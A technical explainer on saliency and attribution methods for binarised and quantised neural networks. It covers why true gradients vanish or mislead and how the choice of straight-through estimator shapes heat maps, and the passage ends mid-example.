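# Gradient-based saliency and attribution in binarised and quantised neural networks

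## Quantised networks and gradient-based explanations

Quantisation restricts the numbers in a neural network to a small set of values, so the network needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Saliency methods, also commonly called attribution methods, explain a network's output by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. Many compute these scores from gradients, the derivatives that training software already calculates to adjust a network's weights.

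Gradient-based explanations have been applied to quantised networks built for small devices. *BinaryCoP* (Fasfous, Vemparala et al., 2021) describes a prototype for building entrances that takes a 32 × 32 pixel image of a face and decides whether the person is wearing a mask correctly or has the nose, the chin, or the nose and mouth exposed. The network's weights are all +1 or −1. The most accurate version classifies 98.1% of test images correctly, on a board that draws a little over 2 watts. The operator of such a gate will eventually want to know why it flagged a particular person, and whether the decision depended on the mask or on a hat of the same colour. *BinaryCoP* investigates this with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that highlights image regions. But the operation that produces the ±1 values has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the software substitutes an artificial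 one, and it is unclear what the resulting heat map measures.

Widdicombe and Julier (2021), in *Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks*, list interpretability alongside size, accuracy, efficiency and resistance to attack as properties that matter in choosing a network for a small device, particularly where safety is at stake.

### Rounding to a grid and rounding to a sign

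A full-precision network computes in ordinary floating-point numbers, usually 32 bits long. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for those numbers by a factor of 4 and the cost of multiplying matrices by a factor of 16, according to Nagel, Amjad and colleagues in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021). The usual scheme is uniform quantisation, which rounds every value to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

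Q(x) = s × clip(round(x / s), n, p)

Here s is the step between neighbouring grid points, and n and p are the smallest and largest integers the format can hold. *Sharpness-Aware Data Generation for Zero-shot Quantization* (2025) uses the same formula and still describes the scheme as the most popular.

A signed 4-bit format has 16 levels, the integers from −8 to 7. With a step of 0.1, dividing 0.37 by the step gives 3.7, which rounds to 4 and represents 0.4. Dividing 1.2 by the step gives 12, which is above the maximum, so it is clipped to 7 and represents 0.7. Rounding error is at most half a step, but clipping error has no limit. A larger step reduces clipping but makes rounding coarser. An 8-bit format has 256 levels, so it can cover the same range with a step of about 0.006.

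Binarisation is the extreme case and keeps only the sign:

sign(x) = +1 if x ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise

A binarised neural network (BNN) is a network whose weights and activations, the values that one layer passes to the next, are only +1 or −1 in most layers. Binarisation keeps only the sign of each value, so 0.37 and 5.2 both become +1, and −0.03 becomes −1. The arithmetic then takes very little computation. If a neuron receives (+1, −1, +1) and has weights (+1, +1, −1), the products are +1, −1 and −1, and they sum to −1. The hardware can get the same sum by counting the matching pairs, doubling that count and subtracting the total number of pairs. Here one of the three pairs matches, which gives 2 − 3 = −1. The neuron then compares the sum with a threshold and outputs +1 or −1. *Back to Simplicity* (Bethge, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites savings of up to 32 times in memory and 58 times in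 speed on ordinary processors.

The "sign neuron", f(x) = sign(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), is a convenient test case. It has ordinary weights, with x₁ weighted twice as heavily as x₂. At the baseline (0, 0) the weighted sum is −1.5 and the output is −1. At the input (1, 1) the sum is 1.5 and the output is +1. Switching on x₁ alone raises the sum to 0.5, which flips the output, but switching on x₂ alone raises it only to −0.5, which does not.

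### Weights, activations and training

A designer can quantise the weights, the activations or both, and for explanations this choice can matter more than the number of bits. Weight-only quantisation leaves the activations in floating point. If a weight of 0.37 is rounded to 0.4, the neuron computes 0.4x, which still varies continuously with x, and the gradient of 0.4 is exact for the quantised neuron. If the activations are quantised too, the neuron computes 0.4 × Q(x), where Q rounds to the nearest 0.1, so moving x from 0.36 to 0.44 does not change the output.

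Quantising only the weights mostly saves memory. Bethge and colleagues note that it reduces accuracy only slightly but brings no noteworthy speed-up, because each layer still receives real-valued inputs. Activations are harder to compress, and *High-Capacity Expert Binary Networks* (2020) attributes most of the accuracy loss in BNNs to binarising them.

Post-training quantisation converts a trained network to low precision without retraining it. Nagel and colleagues find that 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images are usually enough to set the quantisation ranges. With 8-bit weights and activations, their version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, scores 69.60% on the ImageNet photograph benchmark, against 69.68% at full precision. Reducing the weights to 4 bits lowers the score to 68.62%. Other networks are much more sensitive to quantisation. With 4-bit weights, the score of EfficientDet-D1,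 an object detector, falls from 40.08 to 0.31 if each layer's weights share one step size, but only to 35.08 if each output channel has its own.

Quantisation-aware training simulates rounding in the forward pass so that the weights can adapt to it. When Nagel and colleagues quantised the weights and activations of ResNet-18 to 4 bits, accuracy was 9.6% before this training and 68.4% after it. The backward pass needs a non-zero substitute for the derivative of rounding, which the straight-through estimator (STE) supplies. BNNs generally depend on such training. The software keeps a full-precision "latent" copy of each weight, uses the copy's sign in the forward pass and applies updates to the copy.

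The training regime also limits what a comparison of heat maps can establish. Post-training quantisation derives the quantised network directly from the full-precision one, but a BNN and its full-precision counterpart are often trained separately. Fasfous and colleagues, for example, trained their BNNs for up to 300 passes through the data and the full-precision version for 175. If the maps of two such networks differ, the cause may be binarisation or just the separate training.

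### What stays in higher precision

According to *High-Capacity Expert Binary Networks*, most BNNs keep their first and last layers real-valued, along with batch normalisation and any scaling factors. The first layer of an image network has only three input channels, so binarising it would save little time, and its input is already real-valued. Binarising the last layer would also save little time, and many tasks need continuous outputs from it. Bethge and colleagues add that neither layer has a shortcut around it, so the network cannot later recover the information that binarising them discards.

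Some designs binarise the first layer's weights but not its inputs. *A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2026) describes the original BNN this way, with real-valued pixels as input and usually real-valued class scores as output. *DBNN* (2026), a hardware design for classifying the electrical spikes of nerve cells, uses 8-bit inputs and 1-bit weights, so its first layer only adds or subtracts each input.

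Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's sum z to γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β. Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the sum during training, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a BNN this steadies training and also sets the point at which the sign flips. If the sign step follows directly, the finished network can skip the arithmetic. For positive γ the rescaled value is at least zero exactly when

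z ≥ μ − β√(σ² + ε)/γ

so the device stores that one number as a threshold, as Fasfous and colleagues do.

In a BNN, shortcut connections carry a real-valued signal past a binary layer by adding the layer's input to its output. Binary downsampling layers, which shrink the image grid partway through the network, interrupt that signal. Making those layers real-valued fixes this, an approach that *Training Binary Neural Networks with Real-to-Binary Convolutions* (2020) credits to an earlier network, Bi-Real Net. When Bethge and colleagues tested it on a binary ResNet, ImageNet accuracy rose from 54.5% to 58.1%, while the model grew from about 3.4 to 4.0 megabytes. *SURGE* (2026) likewise keeps the first layer, the shortcuts and the last layer of ResNet-18 real-valued, and it leaves the classifier and position embeddings of the language model BERT in full precision.

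For attribution, "BNN" covers two rather different kinds of network. In a network without shortcuts, everything after the first sign step depends on the image only through values of ±1. If real-valued shortcuts run around every binary layer, part of the signal reaches the class score without passing through a sign step, so the score combines a continuous part with one that jumps.

### Attribution methods

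Write S(x) for the network's score for the class in question and xᵢ for one input feature, such as a pixel. The plain gradient is

Mᵢ(x) = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

and it measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observe that the resulting maps tend to be visually noisy and match the regions a person would pick out only roughly.

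Gradient × input multiplies this sensitivity by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ × ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the product of a pixel's value and its gradient is the pixel's contribution to the score. But the product is always 0 for a pixel whose value is 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the ball can never appear on the map, however much the classification depends on it.

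Their own method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n copies of the image with random noise added:

(1/n) × Σₖ M(x + noiseₖ)

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image to estimate the network's typical sensitivity near that image. Averaging helps because a network's derivatives can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

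All of these methods work near the image itself, and a score can be flat there even though the feature mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, often a black image, to the actual input:

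IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This is the pixel's share of the change in score between the baseline and the image. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the attribution to x is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change. For a continuous network, the attributions sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

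Grad-CAM works on a convolutional layer inside the network, usually the last. Such a layer outputs a stack of small grids, or feature maps, A¹, A² and so on. The method averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight, and then forms a weighted sum:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  and  map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

where Z is the number of cells in a grid. The map shows the regions where features that raise the class score are active. It is coarse. Fasfous and colleagues took theirs from a layer with a 5 × 5 output, so 25 cells had to cover the whole face. The backward pass runs only as far as the chosen layer, so sign steps before that layer have no effect on the gradient, though they do affect the feature maps.

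Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. In its basic form, with aᵢ for the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ for its weight to neuron j in the next layer, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes each neuron's relevance R among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. The rule does not use the derivative of the activation function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that LRP is weak because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. This matters in practice for quantised networks, because engineers routinely merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring layer before converting a network. Merging changes the layers through which LRP passes but leaves the network's function unchanged.

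LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses no gradients from the network. It makes many altered copies z of the input, for instance with patches of the image blanked out, records the score for each, and looks for a simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (S(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original and Ω(g) penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the attributions: they estimate how much each patch adds to the score in the vicinity of this image. LIME needs only outputs, so it can run against the quantised device itself.

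The sign neuron offers a check on these formulas. Without the sign step, its output is 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. For the input (1, 1), the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and LIME without a complexity penalty all give 2 and 1. The basic LRP rule, with the constant −1.5 left out of the denominator, splits the output of 1.5 into 1 and 0.5, which is the same ratio on a different scale. The methods start to disagree when the sign step is restored.

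### Comparing and testing maps

A quantised network's attribution maps can be assessed for agreement and faithfulness. Agreement is how similar the quantised network's map is to the full-precision network's map. Faithfulness is how well a map identifies the features that drive the output of the network it is supposed to explain. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) uses three measures of agreement and a pair of faithfulness tests.

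For two maps u and v with means μᵤ and μᵥ, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(uᵢ − μᵤ)(vᵢ − μᵥ) / √(Σ(uᵢ − μᵤ)² × Σ(vᵢ − μᵥ)²)

It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores overall brightness and contrast. The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes both into account:

SSIM = (2μᵤμᵥ + C₁)(2σᵤᵥ + C₂) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ² + C₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + C₂))

where σᵤ² and σᵥ² are the variances, σᵤᵥ is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants for numerical stability. Suppose one map has the scores 4, 3, 2, 1 and the other has 8, 6, 4, 2. Their correlation is a perfect 1, but their SSIM, ignoring the constants, is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Whether the maps were on a common scale before the comparison therefore matters a good deal.

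Top-20% overlap compares the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels in each map. It is the number of pixels in both selections divided by the number in at least one. A score of 0.5 means that the selections share two thirds of their pixels, and two random selections would score about 0.11.

The faithfulness tests measure how the network's confidence changes as the image is altered. A deletion curve tracks confidence as pixels are removed, starting with those the map ranks highest. An insertion curve tracks it as pixels are added in the same order. Rabbi and colleagues delete to black, insert onto a blurred copy of the image, and work in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels over 50 steps. Each curve is summarised by the area under it, and lower areas are better for deletion and higher ones for insertion. For example, if confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3 when half the pixels have been deleted and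 0.1 when all have, the area is 0.40. If confidence is instead 0.8 at the halfway point, the area is 0.65, which means the map was worse at identifying the pixels that mattered.

Sundararajan and colleagues are sceptical of tests of this kind because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and confidence may fall for that reason alone. Quantised networks raise another problem, because Rabbi and colleagues always track the class that the full-precision network predicted, which is the wrong class if the quantised network predicts a different one.

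### Two questions to keep apart

If the heat map from a binarised mask checker looks nothing like the one from its full-precision counterpart, the gradient may be wrong for the binarised network, because the artificial derivative belongs to a smoother function that the device does not compute. Alternatively, the map may be accurate and differ because the network's answer now depends on different parts of the face. The agreement score would be low in either case. A high score is also inconclusive, since an artificial gradient could reproduce the old map for a network that no longer works in the old way.

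Weight-only quantisation separates changes in the function from the effects of a substitute gradient. It needs no substitute, so any change in the map of plain gradients reflects a change in the function. Rabbi and colleagues quantised only weights, and were left to choose whether an explanation should reflect the original model or the compressed one in use. Before making that choice for a BNN, researchers must establish whether the gradient is right for the network. Only then can the map help determine whether it is still the same network.

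## The true gradient of a quantised network

If a quantised network rounds its activations, and every route from input to output passes through a rounded layer, the true gradient is zero and a plain gradient map is blank. If the network rounds only its weights, the true gradient is usually non-zero and is correct for the quantised network.

### One rounded layer is enough

Suppose a network rounds the activations of one layer to a fixed grid and computes everything else in floating point. Let g be the part before the rounding step Q, and h the part after it:

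S(x) = h(Q(g(x)))

Write zⱼ for the values that g passes to the rounding step, and qⱼ for their rounded versions. The chain rule gives

∂S/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂h/∂qⱼ) × Q′(zⱼ) × (∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Every term contains Q′(zⱼ), the slope of the rounding step. That slope is zero unless zⱼ lies exactly on the boundary between two levels, so the sum is zero however large the other factors are.

The chain rule does not cover inputs that put some zⱼ exactly on a boundary. But if the grid has finitely many levels, S can take only finitely many values. If S has a gradient at a point, it is continuous there, and with finitely many possible values it must then be constant near that point. The gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists.

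*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu et al., 2019) derives the equivalent result for training. Its small network applies weights w to the input, then a binary step, then a second set of weights v. The gradient for v is ordinary because v acts after the step. The gradient for w is zero almost everywhere because it contains the slope of the step as a factor. A pixel also acts before the step, so its gradient vanishes for the same reason. The paper shows that the loss averaged over all possible inputs varies smoothly with w and has a useful gradient. Averaging the gradients of individual examples cannot recover this gradient, since they are zero almost everywhere.

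Using more bits does not make the true gradient nonzero. On an 8-bit grid with a step of 0.006, as x rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its rounded value rises from 0.498 to 0.600. The average slope is 1.02, close to the slope of 1 without rounding. Over the same interval, sign(x) stays at 1. Yet the true gradient is zero in both cases, so a blank saliency map is not evidence that quantisation has destroyed information.

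### The sign neuron

For the sign neuron, f(x) = sign(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), the weighted sum at the input (1, 1) is 1.5. The gradient of the sum is (2, 1), and the slope of the sign step at 1.5 is 0:

∇f(1, 1) = 0 × (2, 1) = (0, 0)

The same answer follows without calculus. If both inputs change by less than 0.5, the sum changes by less than 1.5, so it stays positive and the output stays at +1.

The gradient is zero for both features, but larger changes show that they affect the output differently. Setting x₁ alone to 0 flips the output to −1, whereas setting x₂ alone to 0 leaves it at +1.

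Sundararajan and colleagues call the violated property Sensitivity(a). If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The points (1, 1) and (0, 1) differ only in x₁, and their outputs are +1 and −1, so x₁ must receive a non-zero attribution.

Gradients can also break this rule in full-precision networks where the output levels off, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that gradient maps highlight irrelevant features as a result. But a full-precision network usually levels off over only part of its input range. The sign neuron is flat on both sides of its boundary, so its gradient is zero at every input away from the boundary.

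Zero gradients also affect other gradient methods. Gradient × input multiplies them by the pixel values and SmoothGrad averages them, so both return zero. Integrated gradients adds them up along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and gets a total of zero, although the output rises by 2, so completeness fails. Grad-CAM produces a blank heat map if a rounded layer lies between the chosen layer and the class score with no route around it, because every weight wₖ is then zero.

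### Rounding only the weights

Weight-only quantisation escapes the problem because the rounding is not on the route from the input to the output. The network rounds its weights once, before it runs, and from then on they are constants. Consider a neuron that computes

ReLU(0.34x₁ − 0.16x₂ + 0.03x₃)

Rounding its weights to the nearest 0.1 turns it into

ReLU(0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂)

At the input (2, 1, 1) both versions are active. The gradient is (0.34, −0.16, 0.03) before rounding and (0.3, −0.2, 0) after it, and each is exact for its own neuron. The zero for x₃ is informative here because the quantised neuron ignores that input. Sundararajan and colleagues' companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any variable on which the function does not depend.

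Small rounding errors can still change a saliency map substantially. At (1, 2, 1) the original sum is 0.05 and the neuron is active, but the rounded sum is −0.1, so the ReLU outputs zero and the whole gradient is zero. This gradient is also correct, because the quantised neuron does not respond to small changes around that input.

The argument holds for any number of bits. If a neuron has weights of ±1 and floating-point inputs, each entry of its gradient with respect to those inputs is ±1. Training such a network requires a substitute derivative because the weights are rounded, but computing an attribution map doesn't, since that means differentiating with respect to the input.

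In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a network is weight-only. Google's *Post-training quantization* describes a confusing case in LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), the company's format for running networks on phones and small devices. "Dynamic range" quantisation stores 8-bit weights in the file and keeps layer outputs in floating point, so it looks weight-only. But while the network runs, its operators also round their activations to 8 bits.

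Dynamic rounding can make the true gradient nonzero, because the grid changes with the activations. *Quantization Basics*, the guide to the quantisation library Qwix, says that the software calculates the scale, or step size, from the activations themselves. Suppose a 4-bit version uses the integers from −7 to 7 and sets the step to one seventh of the largest activation. For activations of 1.4 and 0.45, the step is 0.2, and they round to 7 steps and 2 steps, or 1.4 and 0.4. If the first activation rises slightly, the step grows in proportion, and the second output, which is still 2 steps, grows at 2/7 the rate of the first activation. A slight change in the second activation affects neither output. The true gradient therefore attributes the second output entirely to the first activation.

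A map built on that gradient would track the stretching of the grid and be of little use. Networks for small devices mostly avoid this complication because, according to Qwix, they usually need fixed scales. With a fixed scale, the gradient is zero again.

### Shortcuts around binary layers

Many BNNs have real-valued shortcuts, which give the gradient a route around the sign step. A typical block computes

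y = x + g(sign(x))

where g stands for the binary layer and its batch normalisation. The derivative of the first term is the identity matrix I, and the second term contributes nothing:

∂y/∂x = I + (∂g/∂s) × 0 = I, with s = sign(x)

*Bi-Real Net* (2018) describes a network in which every binary layer has a shortcut of this kind. The addition is the only extra computation.

Stacking such blocks multiplies identity matrices, and the product is again the identity. If a real-valued first layer comes before the blocks, and average pooling and a linear classifier come after them, the true gradient of a class score is the same as it would be without the binary layers. Replacing all the binary weights with random ones would change the network's outputs but not its gradient map. If a ReLU follows each addition, the binary layers affect the gradient a little because they help determine which ReLUs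 are active, but they still contribute no slope of their own.

A map of this kind is more dangerous than a blank one because it looks like an explanation. Add a weak shortcut from x₂ to the sign neuron:

F(x) = 0.1x₂ + sign(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

At (1, 1) the true gradient is (0, 0.1), so x₂ receives all the attribution. This ranks the inputs in the wrong order, because setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 2, from 1.1 to −0.9, whereas setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by only 0.1, to 1.

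The gradient can also have the wrong sign. The derivative of y = x − 3 × sign(x) is +1 on both sides of zero, but y falls from 2.5 to −2.5 as x rises from −0.5 to 0.5.

A single layer can determine whether a BNN's saliency map is blank or misleading. If a binary downsampling layer interrupts the real-valued path, every route from the image to the score crosses a sign step, so the true gradient is zero. Making that layer real-valued restores the path and gives a non-zero gradient, but this gradient still omits the binary layers' contribution.

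Credit scoring has a similar problem. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) covers lending models that combine decision trees, whose output changes in steps, with neural networks, whose output is continuous. According to the paper, integrated gradients cannot handle the tree part. Existing techniques can attribute the result to the inputs when the model simply adds the two scores, but the task becomes much harder when the sum passes through a further non-linear function, as when a lender converts scores into ranks. A residual block also adds a continuous part and a stepped part. In a deep BNN, though, the sum feeds another sign step in the next block, so the two parts cannot be explained separately and the results added.

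### Networks with no backward pass

A network deployed on a device often has no gradient. Google's LiteRT tools can convert a network so that its input, output and all its operations use 8-bit integers, and this conversion is common for microcontrollers and Google's Edge TPU chips. The converted network is defined only for integer inputs, so its derivative with respect to the input is undefined rather than zero.

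The software usually omits the backward pass as well. According to Google's *On-Device Training with LiteRT*, a converted model typically has a single function, which runs inference. To get gradients on the device, a developer must write a function that computes them and add it before conversion. Google's example does this for a small floating-point clothing classifier, computing gradients for the weights, as training requires. It does not provide a gradient for an integer-only network.

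Users have run into this limit. In the forum thread *Applying Grad-Cam to a model that was converted to Tensorflow Lite*, someone running a classifier on a Raspberry Pi asks how to produce a heat map from the converted file. The answer given is that gradients are not available from that file and that the best option is to compute them on the original TensorFlow model. In *How to include TFLite inference in a gradient tape*, christian-westbrook tried to differentiate through a converted model and got "None", which TensorFlow returns when it has recorded no connection between the output and the input.

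PyTorch similarly limits quantised operators to the forward pass, according to an older edition of its *Quantization*. When Rahul requested a gradient for a quantised input in *How can I get the gradient of quantized tensor?*, PyTorch stopped with an error because it allows gradients only for floating-point values. PyTorch is now moving its quantisation tools to a separate library, torchao, according to the May 2026 revision of *Quantization* (2019), but torchao still separates the trainable floating-point model from the converted one. *PyTorch 2 Export Quantization-Aware Training (QAT)* (Or, 2026) trains a network with simulated rounding, then converts it to a version that uses integer arithmetic where possible.

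The user therefore differentiates a copy of the network, and the saliency map describes that copy. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested attacks on 8-bit and 16-bit classifiers for microcontrollers. Like saliency maps, many of these attacks use the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. In these networks the number of bits after the binary point differs between a layer's inputs, outputs and weights, so Costa and Pinto judged an exact gradient impossible. The only feasible route was to convert everything back to 32-bit floating point and differentiate the result. They point out that an attack built this way tests whether an image designed to fool one network also fools another. Such images transferred poorly, which they attributed partly to a mismatch between the two networks' gradients. Even if a common number format had removed the practical obstacle, the exact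 gradient would have been zero.

What a saliency map can show depends on which copy of the network it is computed from. The original full-precision network has a true gradient, but its map describes the network before quantisation, so it cannot show any change in the features the device's network uses. Converting the device's integers back to floating point, as Costa and Pinto describe, gives a network with rounded weights and unrounded activations, which is in effect a weight-only quantised network. Its map reflects the changes to the weights but not the effect of rounding the activations.

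A simulated copy comes closer to the device because it can round both weights and activations. PyTorch's *Quantization-Aware Training (QAT)* (2026) calls this "fake quantization". Real quantisation stores each rounded value as an integer, while fake quantisation stores it as a floating-point number, a format PyTorch can differentiate. If the copy rounds its activations, its true gradient is zero, like the device's, so the software has to use a surrogate gradient.

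Even the outputs of a simulated copy can differ from those of the converted network. In the forum thread *Huge accuracy drop from QAT model after convert_pt2e*, a user reports that the F1 score of an image classifier, which combines precision and recall, was about 90% for the simulated copy and about 70% after conversion. For an all-zero image, the copy scored the sixth of six classes highest, at −7.9 against −11.1 for the runner-up. The converted network gave the third and sixth classes the same score, −10.19. All six of its scores lie on a grid of multiples of about 0.309, but the copy's scores do not. The thread has no diagnosis, and the fault may lie in the user's code. But a heat map from the copy would have explained a clear lead for the sixth class that the converted network did not produce.

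Anyone who uses a simulated copy to explain a device should first run both on the same image and compare the scores. If the scores disagree, the map explains a different decision from the device's. When they agree, the copy is a fair stand-in for the device's forward pass, and the map's accuracy depends on the surrogate gradient.

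## Straight-through estimators and the maps they produce

A straight-through estimator changes one factor in the chain rule. When the backward pass reaches a rounding or sign step, the software multiplies the incoming gradient by a chosen slope instead of the true slope of zero. If r is the value that enters the step, q the value that leaves it and h the substitute slope, then

∂S/∂r ≈ h(r) × ∂S/∂q

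The forward pass still rounds, and every other layer still uses its true derivative. Engineers chose particular forms of h because networks trained well with them, without considering explanation. A saliency map computed from a BNN also depends on that choice.

### From the perceptron to BNN training

Yin and colleagues trace the idea to the perceptron algorithm of the 1950s, which trained a single layer of threshold units as if the threshold were not there. Geoffrey Hinton extended it to networks with several layers in an online lecture in 2012. Le, Høier and colleagues write in *AdaSTE* that Hinton credited it to Krizhevsky.

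The term "straight-through estimator" comes from Bengio, Léonard and Courville's *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). Each neuron they studied output 1 with a probability that depended on its input, and 0 otherwise. They wanted to estimate the gradient of the average loss over these random outputs. They proved that another estimator is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but the straight-through estimator is biased. They noted that it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but that this is not guaranteed when the gradient passes through more hidden layers.

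The biased straight-through estimator nevertheless trained the better network. Bengio and colleagues tested both estimators on a classifier of handwritten digits that used 2,000 binary units to switch parts of the network on and off. The test error was 1.39% with the straight-through estimator and 1.89% with the unbiased one. So even in the first experiments, training success did not reliably show that the gradient was correct.

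Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, applied the estimator to networks with both weights and activations of ±1. They added a cutoff, so that the gradient passes through a sign step only if the step's input lies between −1 and 1. Without the cutoff, performance was significantly worse. Their best binarised network misclassified 0.96% of the MNIST test digits, against 0.94% for a full-precision network.

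### One neuron, three maps

The original rule is the identity form, which passes the gradient through unchanged:

h(r) = 1

The rule with the cutoff is the clipped form:

h(r) = 1 if |r| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

This is the slope of "hard tanh", a function that equals r between −1 and 1 and is flat on either side. A smoother alternative uses the slope of the ordinary tanh curve, which fades gradually as r moves away from zero:

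h(r) = 1 − tanh²(r)

The tanh form is one of eleven that Kiemes (2026), in *Training Strategies for Binary/Ternary Neural Networks*, compared.

For the sign neuron f(x) = sign(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), the weighted sum at the input (1, 1) is 1.5 and its gradient is (2, 1). Each form of the straight-through estimator multiplies that gradient by its own slope at 1.5. The results below are original calculations, not published ones.

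| Form | Slope at 1.5 | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | (2, 1) |
| Clipped | 0 | (0, 0) |
| tanh | 0.18 | (0.36, 0.18) |

The neuron is the same in all three rows. A user could load a finished BNN, swap one form for another and get the same classifications but different saliency maps. The map therefore depends on a training choice that has no effect on the finished network's forward pass.

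With a single neuron, the slope scales both features equally, so the identity and tanh maps would look the same once normalised. With several neurons, the choice of estimator can also change how the features rank. Another made-up example is the score S = sign(2x₁) + sign(x₂) at the input (0.8, 0.5), where the inputs to the two sign functions are 1.6 and 0.5. The identity form gives (2, 1), the clipped form (0, 1) and the tanh form about (0.30, 0.79). The identity form therefore ranks x₁ first, while the other two rank x₂ first. Reversing the sign of either input lowers the score by 2, so neither ranking is right.

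The clipped map also depends on the scale of the weights. Halving every number inside the sign neuron gives sign(x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.75), which has the same output for every input. But the sum at (1, 1) is now 0.75, which is inside the cutoff, so the clipped form gives (1, 0.5) instead of (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues criticised LRP for likewise giving different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. In a BNN, batch normalisation sets the scale of the values entering each sign step. Hardware such as the mask checker's keeps only the resulting threshold, so the map depends on a scale that the device no longer stores.

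The identity form has no cutoff and sets every substitute slope to 1. In a BNN made only of weighted sums, batch normalisation and sign steps, the surrogate gradient is then the product of the weights and the batch normalisation scales, so every image gets the same plain gradient map. Max pooling, a ReLU or the clipped form would make the map vary between images, though the clipped form's cutoff can also make gradients vanish in deep networks.

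### A gradient that belongs to no function

For a single sign step, the clipped slope is the exact derivative of hard tanh. Across a whole network, however, the surrogate gradient is generally not the exact gradient of the smoother network with hard tanh in place of sign. The forward pass still uses sign, so the software evaluates the slopes of later steps at different values from those hard tanh would have produced.

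A standard test for whether a set of gradients belongs to any function is to integrate it around closed loops. Integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the change in the function's value, so the integral around a closed loop must be zero. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) defines a conservative field as one whose integral around every closed loop is zero.

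A small network constructed for illustration fails the test. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = sign(x₁), h₂ = sign(x₂), output = sign(h₁ + h₂ − 0.5)

Consider inputs with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.8 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Both lie within the cutoff, so the hidden sign steps always pass the gradient. The output step depends on h₂. When x₂ is negative, the sum is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is inside the cutoff, and the surrogate gradient is (1, 1). When x₂ is positive, the sum is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is outside, and the surrogate gradient is (0, 0). Going once around the rectangle gives:

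| Side | Surrogate gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.1) to (0.8, −0.1) | (1, 1) | 0.6 |
| (0.8, −0.1) to (0.8, 0.1) | (1, 1), then (0, 0) | 0.1 |
| (0.8, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, −0.1) | (0, 0), then (1, 1) | −0.1 |

The total is 0.6, so no function has this surrogate gradient. The total between two points therefore depends on the route. From (0.2, −0.1) to (0.8, 0.1), going right and then up gives 0.7, while going up and then right gives 0.1, even though the network's output rises by 2 either way.

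Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, ran the same test on weights instead of inputs. Spiking networks communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, so they need a substitute slope for the same reason as BNNs. Gygax and Zenke numerically integrated the surrogate gradient around a closed circle in the weight space of a small network. The result was not zero, and it remained nonzero when they took finer steps. Yin and colleagues likewise describe the gradient used in training as "generally not the gradient of any function".

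A surrogate gradient can also point the wrong way. To show this, Gygax and Zenke built a network from steep sigmoids, smooth S-shaped curves that approximate a step, so that a true gradient existed for comparison. One hidden unit feeds the output by two routes, one that raises it and one that lowers it. Apart from factors that are always positive, the true derivative at their chosen weights is

0.05 × 0.070 − 0.1 × 0.0066 = +0.0028

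because the steep curve has almost levelled off on the lowering route. Substituting the slope of a curve a quarter as steep gives

0.05 × 0.227 − 0.1 × 0.173 = −0.0060

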